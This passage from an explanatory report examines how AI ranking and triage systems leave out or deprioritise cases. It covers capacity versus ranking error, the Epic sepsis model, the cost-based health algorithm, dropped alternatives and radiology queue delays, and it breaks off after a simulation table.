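# Accountability for options that AI decision-support systems leave out or rank low

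## How recommendation and prioritisation systems decide what people see

A decision-support system is software that helps a person choose but leaves the final choice to them. Many such systems now use machine learning to recommend, filter or prioritise. A recruiter gets a ranked list of applicants, a radiologist gets a worklist with the suspicious scans at the top, and a lawyer gets the documents most likely to matter to a case. Each of them still decides, but only among the options the system shows, and usually in the order it shows them. Writing about military software that ranks targets and courses of action, Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

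Organisations narrow the options because they have too many to look at. Case managers for Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, receive about 2 million online messages a month, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* record, a public description of the tool that flags messages suggesting a risk of harm. Case managers can't read them all at once, so some have to wait or go unread.

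### An office with 10,000 reports

In a hypothetical case, a public office receives 10,000 reports a year from people who believe that someone is in danger. A model scores each report by how likely it is to describe a serious danger. Staff have time to investigate only 500, so they take the 500 with the highest scores.

The 10,000 reports are the *candidate set*, meaning all the cases or options a system could have put forward before filtering or ranking. The *cut-off* is the score or rank below which staff do not see a case or do not act on it, which here is rank 500. The 9,500 reports below it are the *unselected cases*.

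Suppose 400 of the 10,000 reports describe a serious danger, and the model places 300 of those in the top 500. *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant cases that the system selects, here 300 out of 400, or 75%. The other 100 are *false negatives*, relevant cases that the system labels as not relevant. *Precision* is the share of selected cases that are relevant, here 300 out of 500, or 60%.

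The office can calculate its precision from its own files because staff investigate all 500 selected reports. Calculating recall also requires the total number of serious cases, 400, which the office does not know because nobody has investigated the other 9,500 reports. About one in 95 of those unselected reports is a serious case, so a manager who checked 36 of them at random would probably find none.

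If the office closes the 9,500 unread, the result is *omission*, meaning that the system does not present the case to the decision-maker at all. If staff work through them afterwards, the result is *deprioritisation*, meaning that the system leaves the case available but places it lower or later than it would otherwise have been. The Universal Credit tool deprioritises, because it highlights in red the messages it classes as urgent, and case managers still review the rest in the ordinary course of work. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that the tool had a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3% in 2024, so it missed about one in five urgent messages, and roughly five in six of the messages it flagged were not urgent.

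### Where an option can drop out

A report may never enter the candidate set, for example because the caller gave up on the telephone line or because the report sits in a database that the system does not search. Large recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, lose options in a similar way one step later, when they search the catalogue quickly for a shortlist. They do this because running their best model on the whole catalogue would take too much computation. In a typical version, described in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), the search keeps every item whose measured similarity to the user's profile exceeds a threshold. Designers favour recall over precision at this point because later stages can remove a poor item but cannot restore a missing one.

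The quick search that produces a shortlist can miss most of the items a user would choose. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, Wang (2026) used search methods to retrieve 100 items per user on eight public datasets of products, films and news. The retrieved items included between 2% and 19% of those that users had gone on to choose, a share known as recall. Wang also proved that no reordering of a shortlist can beat the recall of that shortlist. On the Amazon film data, where recall was 2.95%, even a perfect ranker could not score above 0.0295 on a scale that runs to 1. Some published tests hide this limit because the testers always put the right answer in the shortlist. On Wang's three main datasets, that practice overstated realistic performance by 92 to 95%. Wang does not extend the findings to commercial systems, which have richer data and higher recall. The office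 still faces a similar problem, because testing its scoring model on logged reports cannot show how many reports were never logged.

The next stage applies filters, which are fixed rules. *Unifying Generative Recall and Multi-Objective Ranking in a Single Decoder-Only Sequence* (2026) lists the usual commercial filters as qualification review, removal of duplicates and content filtering. In the system it describes, filtering and scoring run in parallel, so an item can receive an excellent score and still be flagged for removal. The office might have a rule that discards anonymous reports, or one that treats a second report about the same address as a duplicate, and either rule would remove a case no matter how alarming its text.

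A case that passes the filters can still get a low score. The Universal Credit model searches each message for particular words and phrases, multiplies each by a weight, and turns the result into a probability that the message is urgent. A message that describes a crisis in unusual words will score low. The model was also trained on data in which staff had flagged urgent messages by hand, but only among messages that contained certain keywords. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges that some urgent messages without those keywords may be labelled non-urgent in the data. If the 79.7% recall figure was calculated from such labels, true recall is probably lower.

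The cut-off can exclude a case with a good score because other cases scored better. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the video feed of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. The ranking model scores hundreds of items per request, and many never appear because the feed runs out of positions. The engineers kept the high-scoring leftovers for 30 days and fed them back into the pool. Users then saw 3.47% more categories that were new to them and watched 2.62% more videos to the end. When the engineers instead added unfamiliar items at random, they found no significant gain. So the scores were informative, and the platform had been discarding videos that people wanted.

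It also matters whether the cut-off is a rank or a score. Averaged over a year, the office investigates about ten of every 190 reports a week. With a cut-off by rank, the same report can make the top ten in a quiet week and miss it in a busy one. The Universal Credit tool uses a fixed score, so the number of flags varies with the messages, and staff have to handle however many there are.

Items that a system selects can still go unseen because of where they appear on the screen. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people on search pages that had an AI-written summary above the usual links. On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling. People concentrated their attention at the top left, as in studies that predate such summaries, and engaged more with the summary than with the links below it.

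Finally, the user stops reading. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, Abualsaud and Smucker found that people do not look at every result but are very likely to click on a relevant one if they see it. Participants gave up on a page mainly because they had not seen the relevant result, and much less because they had misjudged it. Stopping early can be sensible. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) models a firm that has a ranked list of candidates, knows which of them are free and which are busy, and looks down the list for the highest-ranked one of the kind it prefers. The further down it looks, the less likely it is to find a strong candidate, so beyond a certain depth the search is no longer worthwhile. That depth depends on how accurate the ranking is.

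Position has a large effect on the people being ranked. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) summarises a field experiment on a job platform where applicants could bid to move their application to the top. Boosting an application raised the applicant's chance of being hired by more than 40%. Nearly four fifths of the increase came from the higher position, and the rest from a notice telling employers that the application was boosted.

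### When a language model writes the summary or the list

A large language model generates text piece by piece from patterns in the text it was trained on. When a user asks for five options, the model writes five without an explicit candidate set, a score for each option or a cut-off, so there is no sixth-ranked option to look up. If the model runs a search first, the search has a candidate set and goes through the stages described above, but the writing step still has no such set.

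In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with web search switched off, to name up to five brands in each of five product categories. Because the same request can produce different lists, they repeated each request 40 times, collecting 1,200 lists in total. They then measured the share of repeated lists in which each brand appeared. Brands that a model never names can't be found in its answers, so they drew up the set of competing brands largely from market data.

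For Craftsman, a well-known American tool brand, that share was 0% when the request mentioned only a cordless drill. It rose to 35.4% when the request described a buyer and a purpose, and to 81.3% when it included phrases from Craftsman's own marketing. For the outdoor brand L.L.Bean, the three figures were 0%, 5.4% and 88.5%. The researchers picked these two brands because the models had left them out, so the figures do not describe brands in general. They do show that a model can omit an option even when its training text contained plenty about it, and that a user who phrases a request normally may never learn of that option.

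A checker can compare a summary with its source, but it is hard to say which parts of the source belonged in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of hospital stays. They counted a sentence from the patient's notes as omitted if a clinician would probably have included its content and the summary did not cover it. The first condition matters most because a summary is meant to leave out most of the record, so a plain count of missing sentences would be useless. Across 5,000 admissions and 2.9 million sentences, 63.5% of the sentences had no bearing on anything in the clinician-written summary.

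Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because a checker can compare each statement in a summary with the clinical notes, but has no list of what the summary left out. Omissions may also be more common. In an evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements across 147 AI-written chart summaries. The detector that Lin's team built ranks the source sentences by importance and checks the top 100 against the summary, so it can miss omissions ranked below that cut-off. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the omissions it flagged per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model throughout.

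Readers may not notice that anything is missing. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial documents, cites earlier experiments in which fluent, plausible AI-written text changed what people bought. If the office replaced its ranked list with a weekly digest written by a language model, staff would no longer even know that 9,500 reports lay below the cutoff.

### Who controls what

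*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, guidance from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides this into answerability (who must give the justification) and auditability (the records that let others check it). Both begin before anything goes wrong. A team that decides which features of a case to feed into a model should record who decided and why, so that it can show those records to a rejected job applicant who asks for an explanation.

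Only people and organisations can owe such a duty, not a model, and several of them shape a single list. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* record names most of those who shape the list one tool produces. The tool checks about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help.

| Role | What the role controls | In the Vulnerability Scanner |
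|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the system and sets its default target and behaviour | What the score predicts, the training data, the default settings | Mainly staff of the consultancy Accenture, under the department's project managers, using a language model from Facebook AI |
| Deployer: puts the system to use | Usually the cut-off, the staffing, and what happens to unselected cases | The department |
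| User: makes decisions with the output | How far down to read, whether to look elsewhere, whether to act | An analytics team that assesses the daily list, and the benefit staff who follow it up |
| Overseer: checks how the system and its users perform | What to inspect and what evidence to ask for | The Government Internal Audit Agency, among others |
| Affected person: the one whose case the system ranks or leaves out | What to write, and whether to write again | Benefit claimants |

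The categories overlap, because the Department for Work and Pensions managed both the building and the use of the scanner and so appears in two rows of the table. During testing, people reviewed the outputs by hand every day and adjusted the thresholds. The department reports better precision as a result but publishes no figure for recall, and raising a threshold commonly improves precision but lowers recall. Ordinary casework continues alongside the scanner, which limits the harm when the scanner misses a letter. Claimants have the least control, and a claimant whose letter is left off the list has no obvious way of finding out.

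### Technical, staffing and value choices

Some choices in the office with 10,000 reports are technical, such as which kind of model to use, how to treat misspelt words and how often to retrain. The office can largely settle these with data. For example, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used German administrative records to predict which jobseekers would stay unemployed longest. They compared a complex model with a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper, and the tree's recall was only 1 to 8% lower.

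The office's capacity of 500 cases is a staffing choice, and it limits what any model can achieve. Fischer-Abaigar and his co-authors write α for the share of cases that staff can examine and β for the share that need help. When α is no larger than β, even a perfect model can reach a recall of at most α/β. In the office, α is 5%. With 400 serious reports, β is 4%, and a perfect ranking would find them all. With 800, β would be 8%, and a perfect ranking would find 500 of them, or 62.5%. The other 300 would not be investigated, even though the model had made no mistake about them.

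Real models are far from perfect, which makes screening capacity matter more. In the German data, about 15% of jobseekers became long-term unemployed. The elaborate model found 28% of them when the employment office could screen 10% of all jobseekers, and 56% when it could screen 25%. To find 75% of them, the office would have had to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the share at risk.

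Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also worked out when to spend money on staff and when to spend it on the model. They assumed that outcomes and errors follow bell curves and that a false alarm does no harm. Where α is no larger than β and the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, a small increase in capacity raises recall at least as much as an equal increase in the variation explained. If its model were moderately good, the office with 800 serious reports would fall in that range, and 100 more investigations a year would raise recall at least as much as one more percentage point of explained variation. Improving the model can be the better choice once costs are considered, or when the model is close to useless or close to perfect.

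Other choices are about values, and the most consequential is what the score should predict. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how systems turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, and points out that each translation involves a judgement about what should count. If the office trains its model to predict whether investigators will confirm a report, dangers that are hard to prove will rank below those that leave visible evidence, even if they are more serious.

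Even the figure of 400 serious reports depends on such a judgement. If the office lowers its standard of seriousness, the same 10,000 reports may contain 800 serious ones, and its recall changes even though the model has not. The office must also decide whether one report of mortal danger outweighs five of moderate danger, and whether a long wait should count. If it reserves 50 of its 500 places for the oldest reports, it will probably find fewer serious cases, but people with low scores will have some chance of being considered. More accurate prediction would change how many serious cases the office misses by reserving those places, but the office would still have to decide whether to reserve them.

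## How leaving something out differs from making an error

Suppose the office with 10,000 reports adopts the lower standard of seriousness, so that 800 reports a year need action. Staff still investigate 500, of which 350 need action, leaving 450 that need action unselected. Staff could not have investigated more than 500 reports in any order, so not all 450 can be counted as the model's mistakes.

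A relevant case or a reasonable option can be missed for at least four reasons. The model may assess the case incorrectly. It may assess the case correctly, but staff run out of time before they reach it. It may accurately predict the wrong thing, such as cost when the office cares about need. Or the system may show only one of several reasonable options when none is best. These problems need different remedies, and ordinary accuracy tests detect only some of them.

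| Why it is missing | Does a correct answer exist? | Would an accuracy score reveal the problem? | What would fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False negative:** the model labels a relevant case as not relevant | Yes | Yes, if testers find out the truth about unselected cases | A better model, better data or a lower cut-off |
| **Capacity exclusion:** staff cannot reach a relevant case | Yes | Only in part: recall falls, but recall alone does not separate a staff shortage from bad ranking | More staff |
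| **Wrong target:** the model ranks cases by something other than the purpose of the decision | Yes, once the organisation has settled the purpose | Not if testers score the model against the same target | A different target |
| **Dropped alternative:** the system leaves out a reasonable option where none is best | No single one | No | Showing the alternatives and what each would sacrifice |

### Too few staff or a poor ranking

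Even with a perfect ranking, the office would find only 500 of the 800 reports and leave 300 unseen. Its real ranking leaves 450 unseen, so 300 of those are due to capacity and 150 to ranking error.

The same split works for any office. Let *N* be the number of cases that need action, *K* the number that staff can examine, and *T* the number of relevant cases they find. When *K* is no larger than *N*:

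missed cases = (*N* − *K*) + (*K* − *T*)

With the office's numbers, 450 = (800 − 500) + (500 − 350). The first bracket is the shortage of capacity, and the second is the ranking error.

The ranking error, *K* − *T*, equals the number of investigated reports that turned out not to need action. The office can count those 150 from its own files without opening any unselected reports. To find the shortage of capacity, it needs to know *N*, which it can only estimate by checking some of the unselected reports. This count stops working as a measure of ranking error if staff can examine more reports than need action. For example, if only 400 reports were serious and staff found 300 of them in 500 investigations, 200 investigations would be false alarms, but the office would have missed only 100 serious reports.

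Hiring staff changes the split even if the model stays the same. Suppose the office doubles its capacity to 1,000 and finds 550 of the 800 reports. It now misses 250 instead of 450. But a perfect ranking would have found all 800, so all 250 misses count as ranking error, up from 150. A manager who looked only at ranking error might think the model had got worse.

The split also gives only totals, without identifying which reports belong to each group. Any of the 450 unseen reports could have filled the 150 wasted places, so the office usually cannot tell a particular caller whether more staff or a better model would have helped, though the report's score can help. A report at rank 501 probably received a high score and just missed the cut-off, while a serious report at rank 9,000 was almost certainly scored too low.

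A better model can change which reports go unseen, but it cannot reduce the 300 misses that are due to capacity. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that expanding capacity is generally worthwhile at least until staff could, in principle, examine everyone in need, which here means 800 investigations. An organisation can also reconsider whether it needs to rank individuals. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a finding from Wisconsin schools that early warning systems can deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk.

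### False negatives: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on patients whose data Epic had not used to build it. Researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6. They identified sepsis from federal surveillance criteria and from diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs.

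Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, so its recall was 33%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only about one flag in eight was correct. The model flagged every stay that reached a set score, with no limit on the number of alerts, so it missed the 1,709 stays because it scored them too low.

Doctors and nurses still gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The other roughly 680 patients had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model did flag 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time, and an alert might have helped them.

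The share of stays that the model labelled correctly would have been a poor measure of its performance, because most patients do not have sepsis. The model labelled about 80% of stays correctly, but never raising an alert would have been correct for 93%. The researchers instead reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

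Even the AUC can mislead if testers include predictions that come too late to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did no better than chance when they used only predictions from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

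Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have found any of the missed patients. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Later tests of accuracy mostly supported the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals, however. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

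Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When the researchers set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits flagged by the new version involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

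The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its cut-off from elsewhere could therefore miss far more patients than it expected. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

The new version's recall is also below 60% if every patient with sepsis is counted. In the first hour of a visit, the model cannot give a reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, recall there falls to about 42%. Faster blood tests might help these patients, but a better ranking would not, because they have no usable score to rank.

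### A wrong target: the algorithm that predicted cost

A model can also leave out the wrong people while doing what its developer built it to do. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them, but it prompted nobody to consider the rest.

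The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

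The researchers compared the scores with patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in medical care. A patient who cannot get to a clinic does not generate a bill, so an accurate prediction of cost will understate that patient's need.

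To see how much this changed the list, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though the models did not differ greatly on ordinary measures of performance. For example, the patients whom the total-cost model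 ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest.

Doctors' review corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is well within the range of chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

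More staff would have extended the programme to people with lower scores, but neither that nor more accurate predictions of cost would have corrected the order. Changing the prediction target did help. After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to use such improvements in a later version.

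Cost was the wrong target if the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs, which was the algorithm's stated goal. The programme was also meant to save money, which gave the manufacturer a defence. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care. Even a health system that cared only about savings would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

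Some health systems still use predicted cost to choose patients. MedPath's registry entry *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each month, researchers take the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs, contact half to enrol them in a care programme and put the other half on a waiting list for ten months. Because the trial includes only these patients, it can show whether the programme helps people with high predicted costs, but not whether it would do more for sicker people with lower predicted costs.

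*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines both Epic's model and the cost-based algorithm in discussing unclear responsibility for clinical AI. A hospital would need different checks to catch the two problems. Comparing Epic's scores with later diagnoses was enough to reveal the missed patients, but comparing the cost algorithm's scores with later costs would have found no problem.

### Dropped alternatives: when no option is best

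Sometimes there is no correct answer for a model to miss. Suppose one of the office's reports concerns an elderly man who is no longer safe living alone. The office could move him to a care home or pay for daily help in his own home. The care home is safer, but help at home would let him keep more independence. If a system recommends the care home without mentioning help at home, its recommendation may be reasonable, but the caseworker has still lost the chance to consider the alternative.

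*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses choices of this kind. *Reasons underdetermination* means that the reasons for and against the options show neither that one is better nor that they are equally good. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose irrevocably between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to say that they have exactly the same value. If they did, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for many people it would not.

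More data would not necessarily help. Kozlovski describes an officer facing a mutiny by soldiers with grievances such as unpaid wages. The officer can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A designer could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but the considerations have no common unit, so the result would mainly reflect the designer's choice of numbers. In the same way, a system that gives safety twice the weight of independence will recommend the care home more often, and its output may look like a finding about the man's interests.

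An accuracy score cannot show that a system left out an option, because it requires one correct answer per case. Testers might take those answers from caseworkers' past decisions. If caseworkers usually chose care homes, a system that always recommended care homes would score well. Whenever the two matched, the test would count leaving out help at home as correct.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Some think the problem is that "better for him" is vague, so someone would have to choose a precise meaning before the options could be compared. Others think one option is better but nobody, including the system's testers, can know which. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal, and that a person can then create a reason to choose one by committing to it. On any of these views, a caseworker who sees only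 the care home doesn't know that there was a choice to make.

One proposed remedy is for systems to detect such cases and pass them to a person. Some theorists go further and say that a system should make no recommendation at all. Kozlovski replies that this could make systems much less usable if such cases are common. He believes they are, but his examples are hypothetical, and he leaves their actual frequency to later research. He also does not explain how a system would recognise such a case.

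If designers do build in a way of choosing, the user needs to see the trade-off. Kozlovski imagines a doctor who follows a recommendation to give an organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the doctor knew only that the system favoured A because of A's age, the doctor could not justify the decision, because other considerations favour B. The doctor would also need to know how the system had weighed age against those considerations. The caseworker likewise needs to see both care options and what the man would give up under each.

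A longer list of options may not be enough. Ji argues that people can have plenty of options and still only appear to have a meaningful choice, because the system has already framed some options as realistic and responsible. Ji also proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the loss of alternatives when a path that an AI system helped to choose goes wrong. If the man did badly in the care home, the office might admit that help at home had been a reasonable option and offer it if it were still possible.

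### A patient who fits two categories

The same missed case can be a false negative under one definition and the result of training a model on the wrong target under another. Suppose a patient in Michigan met the researchers' criteria for sepsis, but the hospital never billed the case as sepsis, and Epic's original model gave the patient a low score. The patient is a false negative under the researchers' definition, but the low score was correct under Epic's, because Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis.

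Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the 2021 study, objected that the model therefore predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. "We know that clinicians miss sepsis," he said. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the team thought Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone defined sepsis too imprecisely to be useful to patients or hospitals.

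One way to classify such a case is to imagine a model that predicts the developer's chosen target perfectly. If that model would still have left the patient out, the choice of target caused the omission; otherwise, the real model made an error. A perfect predictor of billed sepsis would leave out the patient without a bill, so the choice of target explains that omission. Another patient with the same low score and a bill for sepsis would be a false negative even by Epic's definition. The 1,709 missed patients may include both kinds, and retraining the model on the same billing codes would probably help only those with a bill.

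The 2026 test of Epic's new version did not rely on billing codes, but it has a related limitation, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection, so patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated were counted as not having sepsis. A low score for such a patient raised the model's measured accuracy, and a correct alert was recorded as a false alarm.

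## What happens to cases moved down a queue

Moving a case down a queue delays it, and whether the delay does any harm depends on its length and the urgency of the case. Radiology has the best evidence, because hospitals record when each scan arrives and when someone reports on it, and many of them use software that reorders the list. The software checks each new scan for a particular urgent condition, such as a stroke or a collapsed lung, and moves scans that appear to show it to the front. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the software changes only the order. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 87 such tools.

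### One radiologist, 30 minutes a scan

A hypothetical department has one radiologist, who takes 30 minutes on average to read a scan. Scans arrive at random, on average one every 37.5 minutes, so reading them takes up 80% of the radiologist's time, a percentage called the *load*. The software flags 20% of the scans. The radiologist reads flagged scans oldest first and turns to the others only when no flagged scan is waiting. The radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next.

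The formulas for such a queue are standard. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) derives them by adding up the work ahead of each new arrival. Let *ρ* be the load and *ρ*₁ the part of it that comes from flagged scans, here 20% of 80%, or 16%. Let *R* be the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and a scan in progress has another 30 minutes to go on average, so *R* is 24 minutes. (Thirty more minutes may seem too long, but the model assumes that reading times vary widely, and a new scan is more likely to arrive during a long reading than a short one.)

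Without the software, every scan waits an average of

*R* / (1 − *ρ*) = 24 / 0.2 = 120 minutes

With the software, a flagged scan waits for the scan in hand and for any flagged scans already in the queue:

*W*₁ = *R* / (1 − *ρ*₁) = 24 / 0.84 ≈ 29 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for the scan in hand, for everything already in the queue, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime and overtake it:

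*W*₂ = *R* / [(1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*)] = 24 / (0.84 × 0.2) ≈ 143 minutes

The average wait over all scans is still 120 minutes, because the radiologist reads no faster than before. There are four unflagged scans for every flagged one, so reading each flagged scan about 91 minutes sooner makes each unflagged scan wait about 23 minutes longer.

When the software misses an urgent scan (a false negative), the scan waits with the unflagged ones and reaches the radiologist after 143 minutes, instead of the 120 it would have taken without the software. If the software has a recall of 90%, the average wait for urgent patients still falls from 120 minutes to 40, but one in ten of them waits longer than before, and nobody in the department knows which ones until the radiologist opens their scans.

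The size of the delay depends on how busy the department is and how many scans the software flags:

| Load | Share flagged | Wait without software (minutes) | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30 | 17 | 33 |
| 80% | 20% | 120 | 29 | 143 |
| 80% | 50% | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| 95% | 20% | 570 | 35 | 704 |

A scan that triage software misses waits about three minutes longer in a quiet department and more than two hours longer in one at 95% load. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the software also saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings, so the departments that benefit most from reordering are also the ones where missed patients are delayed most.

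The third row shows a drawback of lowering the cut-off. The software misses fewer urgent scans, but the extra scans it flags go ahead of the ones it still misses. When the software flags half of all scans, a missed scan waits 80 minutes longer than it would without the software, compared with 23 minutes longer when it flags a fifth.

Some radiologists interrupt the scan they are reading when a flagged one comes in. Flagged scans then wait about 6 minutes and unflagged ones about 149, including the time they are set aside partly read. The average wait across all scans is again 120 minutes.

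All these comparisons assume that the department used to read scans in order of arrival. Many services already sort cases by the urgency that the referring doctor gives, and a doctor who misjudges the urgency can also delay a case. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a test on 848 stomach biopsies in Wales, 40 of which showed cancer. Doctors had marked six of the 40 as routine, and the median wait for a routine report at the slowest site was 26 working days. In a simulation, the software put all six at the front of the queue on the first day, but it also raised 23 false cancer alerts.

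### A simulated year after year in Hamburg

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulates the chest X-ray worklist at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, including the night shifts, breaks and multiple urgent conditions of a real department. The simulation took the pace of work from 1,408 real examinations and the frequency of each disease from 600 X-rays that a radiologist labelled by hand. It covered 11,000 days and about a million chest X-rays.

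Two radiologists ranked eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. The software looked for all eight and placed each X-ray in the queue according to the most urgent finding it detected. The researchers ran it at one setting that produced few false alarms but missed 18% of pneumothoraces, and at another that missed 5% but raised false alarms on 20% of X-rays without a pneumothorax. They also simulated a perfect classifier. The times below run from the X-ray to the finished report.

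| Rule | Pneumothorax, average (minutes) | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-rays, average | Normal X-rays, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Software, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Software, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Software, few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

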